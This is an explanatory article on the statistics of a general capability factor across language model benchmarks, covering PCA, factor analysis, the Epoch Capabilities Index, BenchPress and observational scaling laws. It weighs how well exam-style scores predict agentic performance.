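# The general capability factor in language model benchmarks and its relation to agentic performance

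## Benchmarks, agents and how a general factor is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The companies that build large language models publish scores on dozens of them, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics, short programming exercises and repairs to real software. Models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others, so a model that beats another at chemistry questions will usually beat it at algebra and writing code as well. A single statistical dimension, the general capability factor, accounts for most of the variation between models across many benchmarks. Both the idea and the mathematics come from psychology, where Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others.

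Language models increasingly work as agents: they receive a goal, use tools, observe the results and continue, sometimes for hours. Published studies seem to disagree about how well a model's scores on exam-style benchmarks predict its performance as an agent. *APTBench* (2025) compares models' scores on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding with their scores on agent benchmarks, and concludes that the general scores are poor predictors. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks, two of them agentic, and found that scores on the agentic benchmarks varied with the same single factor as scores on the exams. These findings can both be true, but explaining how requires some statistics.

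Whether agentic competence comes with general capability matters to proposals for AI that is highly capable without being an agent, such as a system that would explain, predict and prove things but not act in the world by itself. If it does, such a system would already have most of the skill that agency needs, and anyone who connected it to tools could use that skill. If agentic competence needs separate training, a developer could leave that training out, and the missing competence would be a further barrier to using the system as an agent. Competence is also distinct from a disposition to pursue goals when no one has given the model a task, and a model may have either without the other. Benchmarks that score task success measure only competence. Direct studies of agents' behavior may not measure goals either. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies factor analysis to the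 way agents work and finds traits such as planfulness and deliberation, which describe working style rather than goals.

### What makes a benchmark agentic

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call a task agentic when it requires interacting with an external environment over many steps, gathering information while part of the situation is hidden, and changing strategy in response to feedback. An agentic benchmark is therefore a test in which a model acts over many steps with tools or an environment and is scored on the outcome. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives the model a real software repository and a description of a problem, and the model passes if its changes to the code satisfy the project's tests. Terminal-Bench gives the model practical tasks to complete by typing commands into a command line.

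A non-agentic benchmark requires a single response. Kim and colleagues give as examples GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions across academic subjects) and HumanEval (short programs written from a complete specification). SWE-bench Verified also tests programming, but it is agentic because the model has to find the relevant files, try something and read the error messages, whereas on HumanEval it has everything it needs at the start.

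A language model by itself only produces text. A harness is the software that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. At each turn, the model reads the history and chooses a tool call, such as a search or a command. The environment returns a result, and the harness adds the call and the result to the history before the next turn. An agentic score therefore measures the model and harness together, which complicates comparison with exam scores. *Messier* (2026), a collection of agents' results from many benchmarks, handles this by keeping only the results from the harness with the highest success rate for each model on each benchmark. Other collections mix results from different harnesses, so some of the apparent differences between models come from the harnesses.

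Agentic performance can also be measured in units of time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. For example, a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The evaluation organisation METR estimates time horizons using tasks that have known human completion times.

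### The score table and its correlations

All the methods below start from a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. In practice, these tables have many empty cells because nobody runs every model on every test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but has only 1,324 scores, which fill about a fifth of the cells.

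Variance measures how widely the scores in a column are spread, and is the average squared distance from their mean. Benchmarks differ in how widely they spread models, so analysts usually standardise each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation (the square root of the variance). Every test then has a variance of 1. The correlation between two tests, written r, is the average across models of the product of each model's two standardised scores. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variance in one test that a straight-line prediction from the other would account for, which is 49% at r = 0.7. Some analysts replace scores with ranks before computing the correlation, which makes the result less sensitive to outliers and to the ceiling at 100%.

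Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, computed rank correlations between benchmarks and found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. The gap is strikingly small, since one would expect two mathematics tests to correlate far more strongly than a mathematics test and a coding test. When every test in a battery correlates positively with every other, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports one for six well-known benchmarks, with positive correlations for all 15 pairs. However, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, correlate at just 0.04, and the analysis required only five models in common for each pair.

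Correlations between tests are similarly uneven in a larger sample of models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analyzes the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles. The average rank correlation between parts was 0.64, but individual pairs ranged from 0.11 to 0.93.

### Principal components, with a worked example

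Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses the table by finding the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, subject to the squared weights adding up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. The second captures as much of the remaining variance as possible while staying uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as tests. A component's variance is its eigenvalue. Each of the p standardised tests has a variance of 1, so the total variance is p, and a component's share of it is its eigenvalue divided by p.

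Take the simplest case, in which all p tests correlate with one another at the same value r. Symmetry makes the best weights equal, so each is 1/√p. The variance of the weighted sum then has p terms of 1 from the tests themselves and p(p − 1) terms of r from the pairs, all divided by p, which comes to 1 + (p − 1)r. The first component's share of the total variance is

(1 + (p − 1)r) / p.

If ten tests all correlate with each other at r = 0.7, the first component has an eigenvalue of 7.3 and explains 7.3/10, or 73%, of the variance. The other nine components explain 3% each. A test's loading on a component is its correlation with that component, and the squared loadings on a component add up to its eigenvalue. All ten tests load equally on the first component here, so each loading is √0.73, or about 0.85.

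The formula also shows that, for a given correlation, the first component explains a larger share of the variance when there are fewer tests. With r fixed at 0.7, the share is 85% for two tests, 76% for five, and close to 70% for a very large number. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports that one component explains 90% of the variance in five benchmarks for 19 models, which corresponds to a common correlation of about 0.88. That correlation is still very high, but the 90% is not directly comparable with a percentage from forty benchmarks.

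Published tables contain both loadings and weights, which are easy to confuse. In the example, each test has a weight of 0.32 and a loading of 0.85. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* lists first-component weights ranging from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research mathematics test, with SWE-bench Verified at 0.23. These weights are not correlations, and with dozens of benchmarks in the table they all have to be small. The important result is that the leading weights are all positive and fairly even.

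If an eleventh, agentic test is added to the ten exams, it might correlate with each of them at 0.7, as they do with one another, or at only 0.2.

| | Agentic test correlates at 0.7 with each exam | Agentic test correlates at 0.2 with each exam |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by first component of all 11 tests | 73% | 67% |
| Loading of each exam | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Loading of agentic test | 0.85 | 0.27 |
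| Variance in agentic test predictable from the ten exams alone | 67% | 5% |
| Typical prediction error, if agentic scores have a standard deviation of 20 points | 11.5 points | 19.4 points |

The last two rows give the answer to the opening question for these invented cases. If the agentic test has a high loading, knowing the ten exam scores can cut the typical error in guessing its score from 20 points to 11.5. If it has a low loading, the exam scores are almost useless for guessing it. Yet the headline percentage in the first row hardly changes, because the first component can be dominant even when one test is nearly unrelated to it. Determining whether agentic performance belongs to the general factor therefore requires looking at the loadings of the agentic tests themselves.

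The loading of 0.85 slightly overstates how well the component predicts the agentic test, because the component is built from eleven tests that include the agentic one, so part of the correlation is of the test with itself. When the component is built from the ten exams alone, the correlation drops to 0.82.

### Factor analysis

PCA summarises a table of scores, while factor analysis proposes a model of how the scores arose. In the simplest factor model, which Kearns sets out in matrix notation, each standardised score is a loading times an unobserved factor, plus a remainder specific to that test. The remainder covers peculiarities such as an odd answer format, mislabelled questions or a topic that no other test covers. Kearns points out that treating PCA as a factor model amounts to assuming that this remainder is zero. The quirks of individual benchmarks then affect what analysts call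 capability.

In a model with one factor, the correlation between any two tests should equal the product of their loadings. In the worked example, where every pair correlates at 0.7, every loading must therefore be √0.7, about 0.84, and the factor explains 70% of the variance. PCA gave 73% because the component also absorbed some test-specific variance. *A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R*, a methods guide for psychologists, notes that PCA and factor analysis often give similar results despite their different purposes. The results differ more when tests are few or correlate weakly.

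Haznitrama and colleagues used factor analysis proper, and their results closely resemble the example. One factor explained 75% of the variance. GPQA Diamond had the highest loading, at 0.94, followed by two coding tests at about 0.92. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, had the lowest, at 0.77. The agentic tests fell in between, with Terminal-Bench at 0.83 and τ-Bench, which tests conversational agents, at 0.82. By the product rule, these two should correlate at about 0.68 if a single factor accounts for their correlation. A much higher observed correlation would suggest that agentic tests share something beyond general capability.

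Any factor describes differences among the models in the table, so a different set of models could yield a different factor. When the data support more than one factor, analysts can also rotate the axes without changing how well the factors fit the scores. They can describe the same scores as an exam ability and an agentic ability that correlate with each other, or as one general ability plus an agentic ability that explains some of the remaining variation. A claim that agentic ability is "separate" therefore depends partly on the analyst's choice of rotation.

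### How many dimensions are real

PCA always returns as many components as there are tests, and the first will be the largest even in a table of random numbers. With few models, chance correlations can make that component look meaningful. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn published in 1965, checks for this. The analyst generates many random tables the same size as the real one, computes the eigenvalues of each, and keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds a threshold set by the random ones, commonly their 95th percentile. An older rule keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, and tends to keep too many.

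Parallel analysis can overturn an apparent general factor, so the first component's share of the variance is not enough to establish one. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) analyzed agent safety benchmarks and two capability measures across 18 models. The first component explained 48.7% of the variance, but the median correlation between benchmarks was only 0.22. When the analysis used ranks instead of raw scores, the component's share fell to 40.8% and parallel analysis retained no factor. The paper therefore does not infer a general factor. The first component in Epoch AI's much larger table also explains only about half the variance, but parallel analysis clearly supports it, and a second component is borderline.

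In large samples, parallel analysis can recommend keeping even minor factors. In Kearns's data the first eigenvalue was 11.70 out of a possible 19, about 62% of the variance, yet parallel analysis recommended keeping five factors. With more than four thousand models, chance correlations are close to zero, so even a minor dimension exceeds the threshold. A dominant general factor is therefore no evidence that there is only one dimension.

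The choice of tests also limits which dimensions can be detected. In the low-loading example above, the second component consists almost entirely of the agentic test, and its eigenvalue is 0.94, too small for any of these rules to keep. If the single agentic test is replaced with four that correlate at 0.7 with each other and still at 0.2 with the exams, the second eigenvalue rises to about 2.7, even though the models' abilities haven't changed. A battery with one agentic test cannot reveal an agentic dimension even if one exists, and a battery with two, like that of Haznitrama and colleagues, has only a modest chance of doing so.

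### Item response theory and incomplete tables

PCA needs a complete table of scores, but benchmark tables have missing entries. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* discarded every model with a missing score, which left 19 models. Epoch AI's component analysis instead kept models with at least eight scores and filled each gap from the five most similar cases. This keeps more data, but it estimates the missing scores from the same patterns that the analysis is meant to measure.

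Item response theory avoids the problem by modelling only the scores that exist. It places test-takers' abilities and test items' difficulties on one scale. *Messier* fits the simplest version, the Rasch model, to agents' results on individual tasks. In this version, the probability that a model with ability θ completes a task of difficulty β is 1/(1 + e^(β − θ)). The chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher. The shared scale makes it possible to compare a model that took a hard test with one that took an easy test, provided enough other models' scores link the two tests.

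Ho and colleagues apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. Their predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, the slope α measures how sharply the benchmark separates models, and σ is the S-shaped curve of the Rasch formula. Only differences on the scale have meaning, so they set a reference point by giving WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning about sentences, difficulty 0 and slope 1. On this scale, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula then predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%, a small gap because the test is easy for both models. The score gap would be much larger on a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty between the two models' capabilities.

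This method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a continuously updated scale on which Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A model needs at least four benchmark results to receive a value, and a highly specialised model can receive a low value despite excelling in its own field. Unlike PCA, the ECI assumes a single dimension, as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot find a second. Evidence of a second dimension has to come from the residuals, the gaps between models' actual scores and those the scale predicts.

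### What "loads on the factor" can mean

The statement that agentic performance loads on the general factor can carry three different claims, and evidence for one may leave the others open.

The weakest claim is that scores on the general factor correlate with scores on agentic benchmarks. The loadings of 0.83 and 0.82 from Haznitrama and colleagues support it directly. So does *Messier*, which ranks 74 models by success on its tasks and finds a rank correlation of 0.84 with the ECI. But the ECI itself draws on agentic benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and the factor in the ten-benchmark study drew on Terminal-Bench and τ-Bench. In both cases, agentic results are correlated with a measure that agentic results helped to define.

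A claim of prediction is stronger than one of correlation, because it means that non-agentic scores alone are enough to forecast agentic ones. In a battery with many agentic tests, those tests can load strongly on the first component even if exams predict them poorly. For example, if five exams and five agentic tests correlate at 0.7 within each group and 0.3 between the groups, all ten load at 0.73 on the first component, but the five exams alone predict only 12% of the variance in any agentic test. Testing for prediction therefore requires building the factor from exams only and holding back the agentic results. *APTBench* comes closer to this test by comparing the two kinds of benchmark directly, but it also notes that many of the models had already converged on similar general scores, and a narrow range on one variable weakens any correlation with it.

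The strongest claim is that nothing systematic is left once the factor is removed. This can be false even when the factor predicts agentic scores well. Suppose two agentic tests each correlate at 0.7 with every exam, as in the high-loading example, but at 0.85 with each other. A single factor accounts for 0.70 of that 0.85 and leaves 0.15 unexplained. Each test has only 0.30 of its variance outside the factor, so the residuals correlate at 0.15/0.30, or 0.5. A model that does better than expected from its exam scores on one agentic test will therefore tend to do so on the other. Every benchmark leaves some residual, and a test with few tasks or an erratic harness will have large residuals that are only noise. Residuals count against the claim only if they recur across several agentic benchmarks or across successive models from one developer.

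## The view that one general factor explains most differences between models

On this view, language models have many skills, but models that are better at one tend to be better at the others, so a single number for overall strength can reproduce most of a table of benchmark scores. Most of the remaining variation is either specific to one benchmark or noise. A model's scores on other benchmarks are therefore the first thing to consider when predicting its score on an unfamiliar one, and the subjects of those benchmarks matter surprisingly little.

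### The first factor analyses

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a Stanford University collection of tests run on many models. They found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling (roughly, skill at predicting text). Models that were strong in one factor tended to be strong in the others, but a single factor was not enough to explain the differences in scores.

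Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, reached a different answer with a much larger sample. For the version published in the journal *Intelligence* in 2024, they downloaded scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many were near-copies, because people often train an existing model a little more and upload it under a new name. Near-copies inflate the sample without adding independent cases, so Ilić and Gignac removed models that a clustering algorithm flagged as redundant, and then models with similar names and the same number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a neural network). This left 591 models. Two larger samples, filtered less strictly, gave very similar results.

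The 12 tests were chosen to represent four abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73.

Ilić and Gignac expected a general factor with four narrower factors beneath it, but that model gave impossible estimates (negative variances). Parallel analysis suggested one factor, but a model with only one factor fitted poorly, scoring 0.814 on an index where 0.95 is the usual threshold. The model that fitted had a general factor for all 12 tests and a narrower factor for only the knowledge and reading tests. It also allowed for extra similarity within three pairs of tests, such as the two history exams. The general factor explained 65.6% of the variance, and its loadings averaged 0.81.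 Loadings on the narrower factor averaged 0.50. In a knowledge test with exactly these loadings, the general factor would explain 66% of the variance and the narrower factor 25%.

If every pair of the 12 tests had correlated at exactly 0.73, a single factor would have explained 73% of the variance. The general factor explains less because the narrower factor and the three pairs account for some of the correlation. The general factor also only partly reflects model size. Its correlation with the number of parameters was 0.54, so a straight-line prediction from size accounts for only 29% of the variance in general ability.

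The two studies disagree less than their main findings suggest, partly because they used different tests. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests come from a single benchmark, MMLU, and none of the 12 measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that this narrow set of tests probably inflates the general factor. A broader set makes narrower factors more likely to appear.

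The analysts also differed in how they described what they found, and "two correlated factors" and "chiefly one factor" can describe the same data. In one of their intermediate analyses, Ilić and Gignac extracted two factors that correlated at 0.78. If the two factors are treated as two tests, the first component would account for (1 + 0.78)/2, or 89%, of their variance.

The samples also differed. In the smaller one, with 29 models and 27 tasks, a few unusual models can create a factor or split one in two. The larger sample is less vulnerable to this, but it consists mostly of small open models, with a median of about 7 billion parameters. Neither study included an agentic benchmark, so neither can show whether agentic performance belongs to the general factor.

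### Recent batteries that include agents

The ten-benchmark study by Haznitrama and colleagues, in which one factor explained 75% of the variance, used newer models and much more varied tests. They took the scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates models, and kept benchmarks with scores for more than 100 models, a large enough sample for factor analysis. The benchmarks covered science questions, coding, agentic tasks, reasoning over long documents, competition mathematics and following precise instructions. Parallel analysis supported keeping only one factor.

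Based on the squared loadings, the factor accounts for an average of 77% of the variance in the eight non-agentic benchmarks and 68% in the two agentic ones. The agentic figure is slightly lower, but still higher than the 59% for Humanity's Last Exam. If agentic tests mainly measured something other than this factor, their loadings should have been much lower.

In the same paper, Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three psychological tests for language models and gave them to ten models. The models' combined score correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, as the one-factor view predicts. But one part, a set of visual pattern puzzles, correlated with that average at only 0.09. Ten models are too few to settle the matter, because the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Even so, a strong factor among the benchmarks that developers usually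 report does not guarantee that every test would load on it.

Epoch AI's rank correlations also support this view, without relying on a factor model. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs within the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. Squaring the last two medians implies that a model's rank on one benchmark accounts for about 62% of the variance in ranks on another benchmark in the same category and about 46% on one in a different category, so most of the predictive value remains across categories. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so they do not separate agentic from non-agentic tests.

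However, these correlations depend heavily on which models are included. General capability rises with a model's release date and training compute, so benchmarks whose results span many years tend to rank models similarly. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any sensible test would rank those two models in the same order. When a benchmark's results all come from a single year, the models are much closer in capability, and their order may differ from that on other benchmarks.

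Defenders of the one-factor view can reply that a model from 2025 really is better than one from 2019 at nearly everything. That is a fair reply if the question is what distinguishes models in general, but it does not show that the factor can tell this year's best models apart. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* looks at different periods separately for this reason.

### Predicting missing scores

If one or two dimensions account for most of the table, it should be possible to hide some scores and recover them from the rest. This is a harder test than correlation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, ran it on the largest set of benchmarks so far. They gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. They then merged variants of the same model or benchmark, since near-duplicates would make prediction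 trivially easy, and dropped models with fewer than 15 scores and benchmarks with fewer than 8. The final table has 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23.3% of the cells.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the table as effectively "rank 2". In a table of rank 1, each model has one number and each benchmark has one weight, and their product is how far the model's score is above or below the benchmark's average. In a table of rank 2, each model has two numbers and each benchmark has two weights, and the two products are added. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of the scores, filled the gaps using different ranks, and compared the estimates with the true values. The error was lowest at rank 2. Higher ranks did worse, as happens when extra dimensions start to fit noise.

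Their other evidence comes from small blocks of the table with no missing scores:

| Models in block | Benchmarks in block | Variance explained by first component | Variance explained by first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 11 | 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 7 | 10 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 6 | 13 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

These percentages are weaker evidence for a small number of dimensions than the recovery of hidden scores. The last block has six models, which can differ along at most five dimensions, so two components would explain 40% of the variance even if all five were equally important. The analysis also subtracted each benchmark's mean without equalising the spreads, which gives more influence to benchmarks with widely spread scores.

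The first dimension is general capability. All 133 benchmarks have positive weights on it, and the weights are fairly even, with no single subject dominating. They range from 0.042 to 0.097, and equal weights would each be 0.087. Some of the evenness could come from filling in the missing cells before computing the dimension, but 131 of the 133 benchmarks still correlated positively with it when only the reported scores were used.

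The second dimension separates kinds of task, with coding and long-document benchmarks at one end and competition mathematics and agentic web search at the other. It does not rank models by strength, because the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score higher on it than GPT-5.5. It also doesn't separate agentic tasks from other tasks, because it groups agentic search with mathematics exams rather than with coding. The benchmarks at the coding end tend to be older than those at the other end, which include two mathematics contests from 2026, so the dimension may partly reflect when models and tests came out. Epoch AI's component analysis of a different table also found a second dimension, but with a different make-up.

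Zeng and Papailiopoulos turned this structure into a predictor called BenchPress. It first stretches percentage scores so that differences near 0% and 100% count for more, and standardises each benchmark. It then predicts a missing score from the model's average level, the benchmark's average level and a two-dimensional correction, so it uses three numbers per model (an average and two corrections) rather than two. When they hid half of each model's scores, the median error was 4.6 percentage points. Some of that error is unavoidable, since running the same benchmark in a different harness can move a score by more than 5 points.

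Using models' scores on only five benchmarks (GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1), BenchPress reproduced their known scores across a larger table of benchmarks with a median error of 3.93 points. None of the five is agentic but many others in the table are, so exam scores may help predict agentic performance. However, the median error pools all categories, so errors on agentic benchmarks alone could be larger. It also counts the five known scores as predictions with zero error, and the authors chose the five because they worked well on this same table.

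Prediction is harder for a new model. For each of 27 models, the authors trained BenchPress only on models released earlier and then revealed a few of the new model's scores. One revealed score gave a rough idea of the model's general level, with a median error of 9.20 points. The median error fell to 4.83 points with five scores and 2.57 with ten, again counting revealed scores as exact.

The strongest evidence for a general factor comes from a test in which Zeng and Papailiopoulos had BenchPress predict benchmark scores without using any other benchmark in the same category. For example, it had to predict a mathematics score without any other mathematics scores. Its error did not detectably increase. Error did increase when they removed the benchmarks that correlated most strongly with the target benchmark, at 0.85 or above. A benchmark is therefore predictable when another benchmark correlates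 closely with it, even if the two cover different subjects. This is hard to explain if models' abilities in different subjects vary independently.

BenchPress still predicts some models badly. Its typical error is about 40 times larger for the hardest models to predict than for the easiest, and it is unreliable for a model whose pattern of strengths is unlike that of any other model in the table. Such models are rare among those released so far, partly because companies train their models in similar ways. A developer who deliberately built a model with strong reasoning but little agentic training might produce the kind that BenchPress predicts worst.

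### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Ho and colleagues went further and assumed a single dimension, using the formula score = σ(α(C − D)), which also underlies the ECI. Epoch AI compares a model's capability C and a benchmark's difficulty D to the Elo ratings of chess players and chess puzzles. A benchmark with a steep slope α separates models of similar strength well, but it is informative only over a narrow range of capability.

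Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a pair of benchmarks that make a convenient example. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. Take a model with an ECI of 150, where GPT-5 is fixed. For ARC-AGI,

α(C − D) = 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.966,

and 1/(1 + e^(−0.966)) is 0.72, so the predicted score is 72%. The same calculation for WeirdML gives 59%. A model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% on ARC-AGI and 39% on WeirdML. Moving from a predicted score of 20% to one of 80% takes about 13 ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML.

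A second example links two models that never took the same test. In Epoch AI's data for three mathematics benchmarks, Llama 2 7B has only one score, 17% on GSM8K. GPT-5 has no GSM8K score, but it got 87% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition. GPT-4o mini got 91% on GSM8K and 7% on OTIS Mock AIME, so the other two models can be compared through it.

Suppose for simplicity that both slopes are 1. Each score then translates into a distance between the model and the test, by running σ backwards:

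1. GPT-4o mini's 91% puts it 2.31 units above the difficulty of GSM8K, and its 7% puts it 2.59 units below the difficulty of OTIS Mock AIME. The second test is therefore 4.90 units harder than the first.
2. Llama 2 7B's 17% puts it 1.59 units below the difficulty of GSM8K.
3. GPT-5's 87% puts it 1.90 units above the difficulty of OTIS Mock AIME, which is 6.80 units above the difficulty of GSM8K.

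GPT-5 is therefore 8.39 units more capable than Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B's capability is 6.49 units below the difficulty of the competition problems, so the formula predicts that it would solve about 0.15% of them.

A single link like this is unreliable because GPT-4o mini's scores are close to the ceiling of one test and the floor of the other, where a few lucky answers would greatly change the distances. Ho and colleagues used hundreds of links at once. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and an algorithm adjusted them all together to minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. A small penalty discouraged extreme values.

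Epoch AI's current version covers 41 benchmarks and estimates a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best value. It leaves out models that have fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%, since scores outside that range are weak evidence of how capable a model is.

### How well a single number fits

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 38 benchmarks, including several agentic ones such as Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs. They measured the fit on each benchmark with R², the share of the variance in actual scores that the predictions account for. R² averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. One number per model therefore accounts for roughly three-quarters of the variation on the benchmarks with enough data to judge.

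The mean squared error was 0.0098 on a scale from 0 to 1, or a typical miss of about 10 percentage points. These figures probably make the method look a little more accurate than it is. The formula has 253 adjustable values for 1,324 scores, or about five scores per value, so some of the fit comes from tailoring the curves to the data. However, errors in the published scores and differences between harnesses limit how accurate any method could be.

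This kind of average hides some large prediction errors. Epoch AI's data list eight model versions with ECI values between 138.0 and 138.6, so the formula predicts almost the same score for all of them on any benchmark. On OTIS Mock AIME, their scores ranged from 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning to 73% for a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude models had the four lowest scores. The 37-point gap is much larger than the usual noise in a benchmark, and the grouping of errors by developer is evidence of a systematic difference that a single number doesn't capture.

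Ho and colleagues chose a single number mainly for simplicity, and Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. People who hold the one-factor view think the ECI summarizes most models well. If a model's scores differ greatly from what its ECI predicts, they see that as a reason to look more closely at that model.

The studies also report different quantities, so the percentages in the table below cannot be used to rank them. A factor's share of the variance, a component's share in a small block of scores with none missing, and the R² of a fitted curve would differ even if all three were calculated from the same scores. Published figures for the same study sometimes differ too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos write that Ilić and Gignac's factor explains 85% of the variance, but the journal article gives 65.6%.

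| Study | Sample | Battery | Method | Share explained | Agentic tests included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | 27 HELM tasks | Factor analysis | Three correlated factors | No |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 tests, nine of them from MMLU | General factor plus one narrower factor | 65.6% for the general factor | No |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 models | 10 benchmarks | Factor analysis | 75% for one factor | Yes, two |
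| Epoch AI | At least 5 shared models per pair | 15 or 17 benchmarks (Epoch AI gives both numbers) | Rank correlations | No share; median correlation 0.73 | Yes |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 models | 133 benchmarks | Recovery of hidden scores; components of complete blocks | 78–90% for one component and 91–98% for two, in complete blocks | Yes, many in the full table |
| Ho and colleagues | 179 models | 38 benchmarks | One-dimensional curve fitted to all scores | Average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores | Yes, several |

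## The view that agentic success follows from general capability

A model working as an agent spends most of its time on things that exams also test. It reads instructions, reasons about a problem, writes code, checks the result, and repeats these steps with new information. On this view, a model that is better at these things will be a better agent, so its scores on non-agentic benchmarks are enough to predict its scores on agentic ones. Because this is a claim about prediction, not just correlation, the most relevant studies are those that hid some agentic scores and tried to forecast them from other information about the models.

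### Observational scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's performance to the resources used to train it, usually compute (the number of arithmetic operations). Researchers normally find one by training the same kind of model at several sizes. This is expensive, and the result may not apply to models that another developer trained on different data.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) fits a formula to the scores of existing models instead of training new ones. It assumes that families of models, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but that once a model's capability is known, its family doesn't help predict how it does on harder tasks.

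Ruan and colleagues began with 77 base models from 21 families. Base models have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The eight benchmarks included MMLU, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first principal component of the scores explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together explained about 97%. The first component is a weighted average of the scores on all eight benchmarks, which Ruan and colleagues call general capability. The other two give more weight to mathematics and coding.

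These percentages are high partly because the models were so different. The model trained with the most compute used almost 50,000 times as much as the one trained with the least. Benchmarks with widely spread scores also had more influence, as in the blocks that Zeng and Papailiopoulos analysed.

Within a family, a model's position on the general component rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute:

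S = θ log C + ν

Here S is the model's position on the component and C is its training compute. Within a family, each tenfold increase in compute raises S by the same amount. The size of that increase, set by the slope θ, differs between families, as does the starting level ν. The straight line fits well, with an R² above 0.9 in each family that Ruan and colleagues checked.

The last step links the components to the score that the researcher wants to predict:

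predicted score = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's positions on the three components, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the Rasch model. The researcher chooses the weights β and the constant α to fit the weaker models' scores, then uses the formula to predict the stronger models' scores. The S-shape is important because, as models improve, scores on a hard task stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, and a straight line fitted to the weaker models would miss that rise.

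The method worked well on tasks that need only a single response. Ruan and colleagues tested it on four tasks where models had seemed to improve suddenly once they were large enough, including multiplication and unscrambling words. A formula fitted to small models predicted the larger models' scores much better than training compute did. The method can also make predictions for agents built on models whose training compute is unpublished, such as OpenAI's best models, because developers still publish those models' exam scores.

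### Predicting GPT-4's performance as an agent

For the agentic test, Ruan and colleagues switched to models trained to follow instructions, since base models make poor agents. They found the components from seven exam-style benchmarks and used them to predict scores on two collections of agentic tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. For each collection, they held out the top 10% of models and fitted the formula to the rest. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. All three predictions were close to the actual scores.

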